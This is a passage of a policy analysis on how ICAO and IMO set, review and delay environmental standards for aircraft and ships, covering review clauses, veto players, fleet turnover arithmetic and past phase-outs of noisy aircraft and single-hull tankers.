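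This forecast is the strongest evidence that the first standard was weak, because it addresses the standard's added effect directly and comes from the regulator adopting the rule. But it is still a forecast, it covers mainly US manufacturers, and it contradicts the White House estimate from five years earlier. The two estimates probably differ because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened to the older models without the standard. If Boeing and Airbus would have upgraded or dropped them anyway, the standard prevents almost no emissions.

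The agency had other reasons to adopt the rule. Without it, US manufacturers might have had to obtain CO2 certification from a foreign authority before they could sell their aircraft abroad. The agency also argued that the limits would stop manufacturers from "backsliding", or building new aircraft that are less efficient than today's.

Arrowsmith and Windhoffer suggest another possible benefit, which is that manufacturers may compete on how far they beat the limit once every aircraft has a certified CO2 value. This could happen, but airlines already had good reason to compare fuel burn, because fuel typically makes up about a quarter of their operating costs.

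### The limits adopted in 2026

The revision tightened both sets of limits. The limit for new designs becomes 10% stricter for large aircraft and 3% stricter for small ones. ICAO announced that this would start in 2031, but CAEP's recommendation sets the date at 31 December 2031, so in practice it covers designs submitted from 2032.

For aircraft already in production, new limits apply from 1 January 2035 and depend on take-off mass. Below 46 tonnes, the old in-production limit still applies. Between 70 and 115 tonnes, aircraft will have to meet the limit that has applied to new designs since 2020. Above 150 tonnes, the limit is 2% below the one for new designs. From 46 to 70 tonnes and from 115 to 150 tonnes, the limit follows a sloping line that connects the ranges on either side.

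The old limit for new designs is about 4% below the 2028 in-production limit. The heaviest aircraft will therefore have to meet a limit about 6% below the 2028 in-production limit (0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94). The table puts all the limits on one scale, with the 2028 in-production limit as 100.

| Requirement | Applies from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| New designs, first standard | 2020 | 96 |
| In production, first standard | 2028 | 100 |
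| New designs, revised, large aircraft | end of 2031 | 86 |
| In production, revised, under 46 tonnes | 2035 | 100 |
| In production, revised, 70 to 115 tonnes | 2035 | 96 |
| In production, revised, over 150 tonnes | 2035 | 94 |

The average aircraft delivered in 2024, at 92 on this scale, would pass even the strictest of the 2035 in-production limits. But that average mixes weight classes, and 78% of the aircraft were narrow-body models, most of them well under 150 tonnes, so individual types are a better guide. Among the heavy aircraft, the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A330neo, which have margins of 9% to 11%, would pass.

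In the middle range, the Airbus A320neo would also pass easily. The A321XLR, a long-range version that weighs about 101 tonnes at take-off, might fail. Its extra fuel capacity and stronger structure add weight, and Hameed and Rutherford put its margin at only 3%. It would need to improve by about 1% by 2035, though a difference that small could easily be due to model error. The new in-production limits would require slight improvements to some aircraft and no change to most. ICCT had called for a limit 15% below the 2028 level, starting in 2032.

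The limit for large new designs looks more demanding, at about 14% below the 2028 in-production level. The A320neo and the 787 would fail it. For the Airbus A350, which entered service in 2015, Hameed and Rutherford give both a margin of 17%, which would pass, and a margin of up to 13%, which would narrowly fail.

However, this limit applies to aircraft that manufacturers have yet to design, and each new generation has typically burned about 15% less fuel than the one it replaced. An A320neo successor with that improvement would be about 23% below the 2028 limit, and one with only a 10% improvement would still be 19% below it. Unless progress slows sharply, manufacturers should meet the limit without much extra effort. The limit may matter more for designs that sacrifice efficiency for range or another quality.

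### Is the in-production limit supposed to be demanding?

ICAO's defence is that the limit for aircraft already in production has a narrower purpose. Owen, who co-led the working group on emissions, explains the reasoning of ICAO's committee, CAEP, in *Emissions Technical*. CAEP created the limit in 2016 to prevent backsliding and to end production of poorly performing aircraft. The committee thinks a technology standard should work mainly through the limit for new designs, which can influence engineers while they are designing an aircraft from scratch.

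If the in-production limit is only meant to be a floor, we would expect aircraft to meet it by a comfortable margin on average. The share of aircraft that fail it fell from about 10% to about 5%, which also fits this purpose, although manufacturers were replacing many of the failing models for commercial reasons. But the committee also modelled six stricter in-production limits. Assuming that manufacturers respond as soon as a limit applies, the stricter limits produced larger reductions in both CO2 and total costs.

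ICCT's researchers disagree about which limit matters more. Hameed and Rutherford argue that the limit for new designs is effectively voluntary, because a manufacturer decides when to launch a new design and can keep selling an old one. At the start of 2025, five years after the first limit for new designs took effect, no manufacturer had certified an aircraft to it. The A321XLR would have failed, but Airbus did not have to meet the limit because the aircraft is a variant of the older A321.

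Long development times explain part of this. Certification alone can take up to five years, so an aircraft submitted in 2020 might only just have been certified. Manufacturers also have few new designs on the way. Almost 99% of the aircraft delivered since 2020 belong to types that regulators had certified before then. Apart from the 777X, Boeing plans no new type until the mid-2030s, and Airbus does not plan to certify a successor to the A320neo family until after 2035.

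A strict limit for new designs can even delay progress. If a manufacturer can't meet it at a reasonable cost, it may abandon the new design and keep building the old one. Hameed and Rutherford expect a strict in-production limit to cut emissions more in the long run, because a manufacturer can't avoid it by keeping an old design.

The 2026 revision widens the gap between the two limits. For aircraft between 70 and 115 tonnes, the limit for new designs used to be 4% stricter than the in-production limit, and from 2035 it will be 10% stricter. Boeing and Airbus will be able to keep selling most of their current narrow-body models, and the main pressure to replace those models will still come from airlines that want to save fuel.

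## What happens when the review is deferred

The aircraft CO2 limits stayed the same for ten years, even though CAEP had called for a review by 2019. The standard contained no stricter level that would take effect automatically, so the old limits stayed in force while states made no decision. How long a weak requirement lasts depends heavily on what happens by default when states don't act.

### The second round for states A, B and C

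Suppose states A, B and C, which prefer levels of 2, 5 and 9, settled on 4, the most that A would accept, and now meet to review it. If the first talks had failed, the level would have been 0, but if the review fails, it stays at 4. A would now agree only to lower it, and B and C would agree only to raise it. If all three have to agree, the standard stays at 4.

Any level from 2 to 9 would be stuck in the same way, because raising it would hurt A and lowering it would hurt C. If A had held the first standard down to 2, it would still be 2 after the review.

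Now suppose the original agreement sets the level at 4 and raises it to 7 on a set date, unless all three states agree to change it. As the date approaches, A and B want a level below 7. C prefers 7 to any lower level, so it refuses, and 7 takes effect. The states' preferences and the voting rule are the same as before, but the standard ends up at 7 instead of 4.

But A can foresee this before it signs. A level of 4 makes A no better off than having no standard, and a level of 7 makes it three units worse off, so A will refuse the two-stage agreement unless it gets something in return. B and C could pay it three units for every year at 7, but that is worthwhile for them only if C cares more strongly about the level than A and B do. Otherwise B and C gain more in total by staying at 4 and paying nothing.

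They could also offer A an easier start. At a level of 2, A gets what it wants and is two units a year better off than without a standard, so six years at 2 would make up for four years at 7. A government that gives little weight to costs several years away would accept less.

A could also sign, stay through the easy years and withdraw when the second stage begins. The trade restrictions in the earlier example, which leave an outsider three units worse off, would be just enough to keep A in at a level of 7. Fixing a stage in advance therefore doesn't keep a signatory in if complying with that stage would be worse for it than leaving.

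The default matters much less under majority voting. If any two of the three states can decide, the level will move to 5 whether it starts at 4 or 7. The ozone treaty, for example, lets a two-thirds majority tighten its schedules. ICAO and IMO could also vote on such questions, but their delegates usually seek consensus, which is why the default matters there.

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the general theory in *Veto Players* (2002), mostly with national governments and the European Union in mind. A veto player is anyone who can stop a change to the status quo. A new policy can replace the old one only if every veto player prefers it, and the range of such policies tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous or their preferences move further apart. If only B and C had vetoes, they could raise the level from 4 to anything up to 6, but if A has a veto too, they can't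 raise it at all.

But adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the others changes nothing. A fourth state that preferred 6, for example, would not narrow the options of B and C. So an agency with 176 members isn't necessarily more stuck than one with three. How stuck it gets depends on the distance between the states at either end of the range and on which outcome the text treats as the status quo.

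### Four kinds of review clause

Negotiators can choose that outcome when they write the clause. The table shows what each kind of clause would do in the example if the states could not agree at the review.

| Clause | What applies without agreement | Level in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Review with no consequence | The old level | 4 |
| Dated stages | The next stage | 7 |
| Dated stages that a review can delay | The next stage, on its original date | 7 |
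| Expiry | No standard | 0 |

A clause that allows delay makes A more willing to sign, because it protects A if the next stage proves impossible to meet. How much it protects A depends on who can invoke it. If a delay needs everyone's consent, C can block it, but if a majority is enough, A and B can postpone the stage together.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, explains why states might want an agreement to expire. States are often unsure who will gain most from an agreement, so they can sign for a limited time, see how it works out and then renegotiate. Because renegotiation takes time and resources, this makes sense only if they expect to learn a good deal. Her main example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some states without such weapons, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to renounce them forever,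 so the treaty initially ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

In the three-state example, expiry returns the states to the first round, in which A will accept nothing above 4. B and C gain nothing from that if A's views have not changed. But suppose A has learned that the standard is cheaper than it feared and now prefers a level of 3. While 4 is in force, A will still block any increase, because 4 is already more than it wants, but if the standard has expired, A will accept any level up to 6.

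Expiry is also riskier. If A has come to prefer 1, it will accept nothing above 2, whereas without expiry the standard would have stayed at 4. Expiry would be especially awkward for product standards, because manufacturers need to know years ahead what they will be allowed to sell. IMO has mostly used dated stages (for example, in its limits on nitrogen oxides from ship engines) with some duty to review them.

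### Ship design: a review on time that changed nothing

In 2011 IMO adopted the EEDI, its efficiency index for new ships, with four stages already in the text. New ships had to match the baseline from 2013 and be 10% better from 2015, 20% from 2020 and 30% from 2025. The requirements were looser for smaller ships. For bulk carriers of 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes deadweight, a table by the engineering company ABB gives a range of 0 to 20% for the 2020 stage.

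The rules also required IMO to review the state of technology and, "if proven necessary", to amend the dates and percentages, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), 70th session, 24-28 October 2016* (2016). IMO reviewed the 2020 stage in 2016, when there was already evidence that the stage was weak for some types of ship. Transport & Environment's *Ship efficiency standards too weak to drive improvements*, published that April, reported that 64% of container ships and 57% of general cargo ships built in 2015 already met the 2020 requirement, compared with 24% of tankers.

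These figures probably understate how many ships complied. The official scores are not public, so the figures come from a simplified index, which makes a ship look about 10% less efficient than the official one does. CE Delft's *Readily Achievable EEDI Requirements for 2020* (2016) corrected for the difference and found that the median tanker and the median bulk carrier delivered in 2014 and 2015 were 20% better than the baseline, the improvement the 2020 stage would require. The median container ship was 31% better.

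CE Delft, a research consultancy working for two environmental groups, then asked what IMO could require without new technology. It considered a level readily achievable if the best 10% to 30% of recent ships had already reached it. By that test, the 2020 requirement could have been 25% to 33% for bulk carriers and tankers, and 37% to 48% for container ships and general cargo ships. The smallest container ships and the smallest and largest bulk carriers might have needed an easier level.

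In April 2016 a working group recommended keeping the existing requirements, but the committee continued the review instead, according to the classification society Bureau Veritas. In October the committee kept the requirements for nearly every ship type. *No tightening yet of mandatory energy efficiency standards*, by IBIA, the trade association for marine fuel suppliers, reports significant support for a stricter 2020 stage, at least for some ships. Shipping organisations objected that IMO would be punishing the industry for exceeding its requirements, and that shipowners should not face "a moving target".

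This objection has some merit. If regulators tighten a requirement whenever companies beat it, companies have a reason not to beat it by much. Announcing the stages in advance avoids that problem as long as regulators stick to them. Opponents also worried that ships would become too weak to manoeuvre safely in heavy seas, because fitting a smaller engine is an easy way to improve a ship's score. This worry applies mainly to tankers and bulk carriers, which have small engines for their size, so it is a poor reason to leave the requirement for container ships unchanged.

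A year later, Transport & Environment's *Almost three-quarters of new ships carrying consumer goods* reported that 71% of new container ships already met the 2025 requirement. Defenders of the index reply that slow steaming, or sailing more slowly to save fuel, made early compliance easy. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The index divides emissions by capacity and speed, so a ship's score varies roughly with the square of its design speed. A ship designed to sail 10% slower therefore scores about 19% better (0.9² = 0.81) without any new technology.

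The index rates a ship's design, so slow steaming by existing ships affects scores only if owners also order ships designed to go slower. Transport & Environment's 2016 study found only a modest fall in average design speed, mostly among container ships. Speed can therefore explain part of container ships' lead, but probably not that of general cargo ships. And if owners chose slower ships to save fuel, the requirement was still weak, because they would have met it anyway. The argument is stronger against a much stricter level, because shipyards that have already cut design speed have used up their cheapest improvement.

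Two other findings suggest that the market mattered more than the rule in these years. New ships covered by the index performed much the same as those it did not cover. A report published by Seas At Risk (2017) found that the design efficiency of new bulk carriers, tankers and gas carriers got worse on average in 2016, although the rule had not changed. When efficiency is getting worse, even a weak requirement can limit the decline.

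The defenders' other claim, that the later stages did drive technology, is harder to judge. In 2017 fewer than 1% of 2,500 new ships reported using innovative efficiency technologies, but that was before the 20% stage began. CE Delft's figures suggest that the later stages required much more of some shipyards. Fewer than one in five bulk carriers delivered in 2014 and 2015 were 30% better than the baseline, so most designs of that period would have had to improve before 2025. It is therefore plausible that the last stage pushed shipyards towards better hulls, energy-saving devices or fuels with less carbon. To confirm this, researchers would have to separate the rule's effect from that of fuel prices, which also affect what owners order.

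In 2019, after adopting its first climate strategy, IMO brought the last stage forward from 2025 to 2022 for some ship types, but not for tankers and bulk carriers. It also made the percentages for container ships depend on size. They range from 30% for small ships to 50% for very large ones, according to DNV GL's *New GHG regulations for ships approved during IMO MEPC 75 meeting* (2020). The top figure is close to the 48% that the best tenth of container ships had reached by 2015.

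For container ships, the 2016 decision left the 20% requirement in place for about two years before a stricter one replaced it. Without the stages, a review that changed nothing would have left the index at its 2013 level, with no improvement required.

### Sulphur: a delay that states had to vote for

At the same meeting in October 2016, the committee had to decide when to tighten the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. In 2008 IMO had agreed to lower the worldwide limit from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% in 2020. By 2018 it had to finish a review of whether enough low-sulphur fuel would be available. The 0.5% limit would start in 2020 unless the parties decided after the review that ships could not comply by then, in which case it would start in 2025.

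The committee had an official study, led by CE Delft, which concluded that refineries could supply enough fuel, and a rival study for shipping and oil industry associations, which concluded that they could not. Bureau Veritas reports that the committee confirmed 1 January 2020 after a lengthy discussion.

The clause put the burden of proof on those who wanted to wait. They had to persuade the other parties that compliance was impossible, not just that experts disagreed. The most they could gain was a delay from 2020 to 2025, the only alternative date. States that were reluctant in 2008 had also received a lot in return for agreeing, including twelve years' notice and protection against a fuel shortage.

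In one week the same committee declined to change two texts, leaving in place what negotiators had written years earlier. The permitted sulphur content of fuel fell to a seventh of its previous level, but the efficiency requirement for container ships rose on schedule only to a level that most new ones already met.

The default was probably only one reason the sulphur date held. The European Union had already legislated for a 0.5% limit in its own waters from 2020, whatever IMO decided, so a delay would have been worth less to shipowners. Shipowners could also keep burning the old fuel if they fitted equipment to clean the exhaust. Two decisions are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

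### Carbon ratings: a review with blanks to fill in

Under IMO rules, each large ship gets a yearly carbon-intensity rating from A to E. In 2023, the level required for a middle grade was 5% below the 2019 reference level, and it then tightened by two percentage points a year to 11% in 2026. IMO left the figures for 2027 to 2030 blank pending a review due by 1 January 2026.

The committee filled in the blanks in April 2025, ahead of the deadline. The requirement now tightens by 2.625 percentage points a year and reaches 21.5% below the reference level in 2030. The review clause did not require tightening, but the blanks worked a little like an expiry date. The text had no figure for 2027, so states could not leave it unchanged the way they had left the efficiency index unchanged in 2016.

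The new figures may still be weak. In March 2026 seven Pacific island states told IMO that the rules were not strong enough to produce meaningful gains in efficiency, as Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Islands Push IMO to Tighten CII Amid Net-Zero Framework Delay* reported. The penalty for a bad rating is also mild. A ship rated E, or D three years in a row, has to carry out an improvement plan.

States can also change how ships earn a rating without changing the yearly percentages. PortNews' *Six nations push IMO to exclude severe weather from ship carbon ratings* (2026) describes a proposal from Argentina, Panama and four other states, supported by three shipping organisations, to exclude fuel burned and distance sailed in severe weather from the ratings. For ships under 200 metres long, severe weather would mean waves above 4.5 metres or average winds above 19 metres per second. The argument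 for the proposal is that ships serving remote islands at high latitudes get worse ratings through no fault of their own. The proposal would also make the same rating easier to reach for any ship that often sails in severe weather.

### The Net-Zero Framework: a postponed adoption

IMO has never adopted the Net-Zero Framework, so its members are still in the first round of bargaining. Until they adopt it, none of its stages can take effect, and ships face no fuel standard or charge on emissions. A late review, or a review that changes nothing, is different because it leaves an earlier requirement in force.

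IMO does have a climate strategy, which its members adopted unanimously in 2023. It sets goals of cutting shipping's emissions by 20% to 30% by 2030 and 70% to 80% by 2040, compared with 2008, and reaching net-zero emissions by around 2050. But these goals apply to the whole sector, and no shipowner breaks a rule if the sector misses them. Another goal is for low-carbon fuels to make up at least 5% of the fuel mix by 2030. They now supply less than 1%, as IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026).

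The committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. It contained two sets of targets, one stricter than the other, for the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to which target it missed. The money would go to a fund, and part of it would help developing countries.

States met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. Adoption needed two thirds of the parties present and voting, but a motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority. Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year adjournment, which passed by 57 votes to 49. Even if all 49 states that voted against the adjournment supported the framework, they were less than half of those voting.

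Several countries had changed their position after the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and other reprisals, according to Marine Link's *Gearing up for MEPC 84* (2026). In the three-state example, B and C used trade restrictions to make A accept a higher level. Here the United States opposed the standard and used the same kind of threat to discourage other states from agreeing to it.

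In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to stop considering the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the committee refused at its spring meeting but allowed states to propose changes to the draft it had approved. This concession reopened every part of the 2025 compromise to negotiation. The Pacific states had warned that the deal was fragile and could collapse if reopened.

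Reports differ on how much support the framework still had. After the spring meeting, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) described two blocs of similar size. *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reported that observers at the September talks thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system for charging ships and rewarding early adopters of clean fuel. If the observers were right, a framework with such a system might have won a vote.

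But Dominguez said he wanted to avoid another divisive vote. He had a practical reason, since governments would still have to agree on guidelines, certificates and inspections after adoption. A narrow victory might not have been enough anyway, because an adopted amendment fails if parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage object to it. Liberia and Panama, which the United States counted among its partners, register a large part of that tonnage.

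The talks of November and December 2026 produced a three-page outline instead of a legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says delegates approved the outline in the closing session, while Dominguez told them it was "not agreed text". Both can be true if delegates approved it only as a basis for further talks. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) notes that the original framework is still formally under consideration.

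The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft in at least two ways. It replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split into two later, but gives no figures and no date for the split. It also adds an option for shipping companies to invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund, which is based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief points out that a company might profit from missing its target, because it could earn a return on these investments. One delegate said that nobody really knew how the option would work.

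Under IMO's procedure, states must circulate substantive amendments for six months before they can adopt them, so a state that wins a concession also delays adoption. The committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027, when it could approve a new text, and will meet again from 11 to 14 October. The session to adopt the text could follow a week later, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Ships would then have to start complying by 2030. In a statement attached to the outline, Tonga said states were "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

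One of Reuters' sources described a possible compromise with easier targets until 2040 and tougher ones afterwards. This resembles the offer that could persuade A to sign, an easy start in exchange for a strict second stage. But the tougher targets would take effect by default only if the text specified their figures and dates, and the current outline does not.

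## How slowly a new requirement reaches what is already in use

When a stricter requirement for new products takes effect, all the products in use predate it. The requirement then spreads only as owners retire old products and manufacturers deliver new ones. How quickly this happens depends on how long products last and how fast the number in use grows.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Take a fleet that stays the same size, where every unit lasts exactly L years and its owner then replaces it. Each year, a fraction 1/L of the fleet retires and new units take its place. If a requirement covers everything built from a certain date, the share of the fleet built under it t years later is

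share = t / L

With a life of 25 years, the requirement covers 40% of the fleet after ten years and the whole fleet only after 25.

Now suppose deliveries grow at a steady rate g, and have done so for at least L years. The fleet consists of the last L years' deliveries, and the part built under the requirement consists of the last t years' deliveries. Adding up each group and dividing the second by the first gives

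share = (1 − exp(−gt)) / (1 − exp(−gL))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With L = 25 years and g = 3.2% a year, the share after ten years is (1 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.449), or about 50%.

The table compares two fleets that both have 1,000 units when the requirement begins.

| Years since the start | Share covered, no growth | Share covered, 3.2% growth | Old units left, no growth | Old units left, 3.2% growth |
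|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 800 | 858 |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 600 | 692 |
| 15 | 60% | 69% | 400 | 497 |
| 20 | 80% | 86% | 200 | 269 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Growth raises the share of new units by adding more of them, but it doesn't remove any old ones. After ten years the growing fleet has 685 new units and the constant fleet has 400. The growing fleet also has more old units left, because a fleet that has been growing is younger, so fewer of its units reach age 25 during those ten years.

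The share covered can therefore make progress look better than it is. If each new unit burns 15% less fuel than an old one, the constant fleet burns 6% less fuel after ten years, but the growing fleet burns 27% more. Growth also shortens the wait for 90% coverage only slightly, from 22.5 years to about 21.

### What a year of delay costs

If a stricter requirement starts a year late, manufacturers build one more year's worth of units to the old level. The extra pollution is

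cost of delay = units delivered in a year × excess per unit per year × years in service

Suppose manufacturers deliver 1,000 units a year, each emits one tonne a year more than it would have under the stricter requirement, and each stays in use for 25 years. Delaying the requirement by one year then adds 25,000 tonnes. Only 1,000 tonnes of this is emitted in the first year, and most of it is emitted long after the delegates who agreed to the delay have left. ICAO's committee meets every three years, so missing one meeting would add 75,000 tonnes in this example, or more if deliveries are growing.

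The average excess per unit depends on what manufacturers would have built without the requirement. If 95% of new units already meet the stricter level, the delay affects only 50 units a year and adds 1,250 tonnes. The aircraft CO2 limit for 2028 is close to this case, since only about 5% of the passenger aircraft delivered in 2024 would fail it. Delaying a weak requirement does little harm, however long the products last, while delaying one that would have changed what factories build does much more.

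It also matters whether the harm accumulates. An aircraft's noise stops when it stops flying, but much of its CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

### Emissions from aircraft that already exist

Commercial aircraft last 25 to 40 years, according to *Aircraft Noise* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Cargo airlines often buy old passenger aircraft, which keeps the planes in use for longer.

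To allow for this, modellers replace the fixed life with two curves. A survival curve gives the share of units still in service at each age, and an activity curve gives how much a unit of that age is used. Suppose all units work full time for 20 years, then half are retired and the rest work half time for another 20. The average unit is in service for 30 years but does only 25 years' worth of full-time work (20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20). Counting old units therefore overstates their pollution if owners use them less.

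Kumar and Rutherford (2024), in *Lifetime emissions from aircraft under a net-zero carbon budget*, used such curves to estimate how much CO2 existing airliners will emit before they retire. For each type of aircraft, they multiplied the number in service by the CO2 emitted per flight hour and the hours that the surviving aircraft would fly each year. Both the share of aircraft still in service and the hours they fly fall steeply after about 20 years.

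By their figures, the older A320 covers 616 km in an average hour and burns 3.98 kg of fuel per kilometre, which comes to about 7.7 tonnes of CO2 an hour. The newer A320neo burns 3.29 kg per kilometre and emits about 6.3 tonnes an hour. If each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, an airline that takes delivery of the older version instead of the A320neo adds about 100,000 tonnes of CO2.

Kumar and Rutherford count 23,689 passenger and cargo aircraft in service in 2023 and estimate that these will emit about 9 billion tonnes of CO2 before they retire. That is almost half of the 18.4 billion tonnes they allow aviation between 2022 and 2050 to reach net-zero emissions. A requirement for new aircraft cannot directly reduce the emissions of those already in service. By comparison, Transport & Environment estimates that the strictest option ICAO considered in 2016 could have saved at most a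 billion tonnes by 2040.

The result depends heavily on the budget, which is an average of four published pathways to net zero, one of them ICCT's own. Kumar and Rutherford also calculate budgets for two warming limits. The existing fleet alone would exceed the budget of 8.3 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C and would use about a third of the 26.2 billion tonnes for 2 °C.

The estimate of 9 billion tonnes assumes that airlines burn only fossil fuel and keep their aircraft for as long as they have in the past. It represents each class of aircraft by a few common models. Kumar and Rutherford tested the method on the aircraft delivered in 2022. Their figure for lifetime emissions was within 1% of Airbus's own, 25% above Boeing's and more than three times Embraer's. Their total for the three manufacturers was 14% above the companies' combined figure. The aircraft numbers they give for each class also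 add up to 25,628, about 8% more than their stated total, and this difference is unexplained. These problems could change the estimate by about a billion tonnes, but the existing fleet would still use up a large part of the budget.

For later years, Kumar and Rutherford assume that the fleet grows by 3.2% a year, which is Boeing's forecast and the rate in the example above. If new aircraft get no more efficient and use only fossil fuel, the lifetime emissions of deliveries up to 2032 will use up the rest of the budget. If much more efficient designs arrive from 2034 and the share of alternative fuels rises to 70% by 2050, deliveries up to 2037 will do so. They conclude that manufacturers would have to reach net zero about 15 years before airlines do.

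These dates come from comparing aircraft's lifetime emissions with a budget that ends in 2050. If an aircraft is delivered in 2035, the emissions from its flights in the 2050s count against that budget. Counting only emissions up to 2050 would give later dates, although flights after 2050 would still have to be carbon-neutral for aviation to stay at net zero.

### Why scope matters so much

The turnover formulas assume that a requirement covers every new unit. If it covers only new designs, turnover starts later because manufacturers must first develop those designs, and it is slower because they keep selling the old ones.

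Before ICAO adopted its CO2 standard, ICCT's *Could ICAO's CO2 Standard Not Actually Cover Any Aircraft* used a forecast of deliveries and ICAO's forecast of the fleet to estimate how much of the world's fleet the standard would cover in 2030. It would cover about 5% if it applied only to designs submitted for certification from 2020, and 55% if it applied to all newly built aircraft. Under the narrower rule, the first covered designs would enter service around 2024, because certification takes three to five years. Most types that manufacturers had already announced, such as the Boeing 777X, would be certified before then and stay exempt for as long as they were in production.

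The higher figure is close to the 50% that the formula gives for ten years of deliveries. But ICAO's in-production limit takes full effect only in 2028, so the two years of deliveries by 2030 will make up only about 11% of the fleet. The lower figure now looks optimistic too, since no manufacturer had certified an aircraft to the limit for new designs by the start of 2025.

How much a rule covers can matter more than how strict it is. A limit that cut fuel burn by 20% but covered 5% of the fleet would save about 1% of the fleet's fuel, while one that cut fuel burn by 4% but covered 55% of the fleet would save about 2%.

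### Phasing out noisy aircraft

Regulators can apply a requirement to units already in use instead of waiting for them to be replaced. Owners then have to modify (retrofit) those units or withdraw them. Regulators did this with aircraft noise in the 1990s.

ICAO names its aircraft noise standards after chapters in its rulebook. Chapter 2 aircraft met the first standard but not the stricter Chapter 3 standard that followed. The United States calls the equivalent standards Stage 2 and Stage 3. Stage 3 dates from 1977 and at first covered only new aircraft. In November 1990, US airlines still had 2,372 large jets that did not meet it. Congress then required airlines to modify or retire all of them by the end of 1999.

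According to GAO's *Aviation and the Environment* (2001), airlines could choose between two timetables for phasing out noisy aircraft. One required them to cut the number of these aircraft by 25% by the end of 1994, 50% by 1996 and 75% by 1998. The other required quiet aircraft to make up 55%, 65% and 75% of the fleet by the same dates. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), granted none of the ten waiver requests, and every airline met the final deadline.

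The FAA estimated that the number of people living with aircraft noise it considered incompatible with homes fell from 2.7 million in 1990 to about 440,000 in 2000. The law caused only part of this reduction, because many of the noisiest aircraft were old and airlines would have retired them during the decade anyway. But without the law, airlines could have kept the rest well into the 2000s.

GAO put the cost at $3.8 billion to $4.9 billion in 2000 dollars, or roughly $2 million per aircraft. A study for the airlines' trade association put it at $32 billion, mostly because it included the full price of new aircraft. For each old aircraft, GAO counted the cheaper of quietening its engines and paying to finance a replacement earlier than planned. GAO's method seems better, since a new aircraft also saves fuel and lasts for decades, but GAO left out the extra fuel that modified aircraft burn.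 In 1990 the association had told Congress that a fleet of only quiet aircraft would cost $175 billion, including the aircraft needed for growth.

Airlines had a reason to accept the law despite the cost. Many airports had set their own limits on noisy aircraft, and more were planning to. Airlines expected this "patchwork quilt" of local rules to force these aircraft out by about 2000 anyway. The law made it much harder for airports to add new restrictions and gave airlines a single date to plan for.

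Other countries also phased out Chapter 2 aircraft, some by April 2002. To protect owners, ICAO urged states in its *Assembly Resolutions in Force* (2002) to spread a phase-out over at least seven years and, during that time, to exempt any aircraft less than 25 years old. It also asked them to consider airlines in developing countries that had ordered replacements but not yet received them. Under these conditions, much of the phase-out consisted of retiring aircraft already near the end of their lives.

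Many US airlines complied by fitting hushkits, which reduce engine noise. A Boeing 727 with a hushkit was about 2 decibels quieter than the limit, while a newer Boeing 757 was up to 20 decibels quieter. Retrofitting made the phase-out cheaper but kept some old aircraft in use that barely met the limit. By 2000, airports were calling for the retirement of aircraft within 5 decibels of the limit. Airlines objected that they had paid for the hushkits on the understanding that they could use these aircraft for the rest of their useful lives.

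States have not gone on to phase out Chapter 3 aircraft. ICAO's environment committee concluded that the benefits would not justify the cost, and in 2001 the ICAO Assembly urged states not to try. A phase-out would also have made airlines pay for new certificates for aircraft that would be no quieter. In 2020 GAO estimated that 96% of large US airliners could meet a later, stricter standard without modification, although 63% had certificates only for Stage 3. Phasing out old units achieves most when they perform much worse than new ones.

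### Withdrawing single-hull tankers

In 1992 IMO decided that new oil tankers of at least 5,000 tonnes deadweight must have a double hull, so that a tear in the outer hull would not necessarily cause a spill. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, the rule covered tankers ordered after 6 July 1993. From 1995 IMO also applied it to existing tankers, which had to be converted or withdrawn at a set age of no more than 30 years. IMO phased in the rule for existing tankers because shipyards could not have replaced or converted them all at once without disrupting the oil trade.

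Under a 30-year limit, a tanker built in the mid-1990s could have stayed in service until the mid-2020s. Two accidents shortened the timetable. After the tanker Erika sank off France in December 1999, IMO adopted a stricter schedule in April 2001. The Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002 carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and IMO tightened the schedule again in December 2003. Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reports that the final date moved from 2007 to 2005 for the oldest category and from 2015 to 2010 for the others. Governments could let some tankers that passed an inspection continue until 2015 or the age of 25, whichever came first.

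Individual states put pressure on IMO by acting first. The United States passed a double-hull law in 1990 that would eventually ban single-hull tankers from its trade, in many cases when they reached 25 years of age. After the Prestige sank, Spain and France acted unilaterally against single-hull tankers (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels*, 2003). A shipowner facing different rules in different ports has less to gain from blocking a common one. In 2001 Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, supported a revised timetable that brought the European proposal into line with US law (Marine Link, *Accelerated phase-out of single hull tankers and CAS*, 2001).

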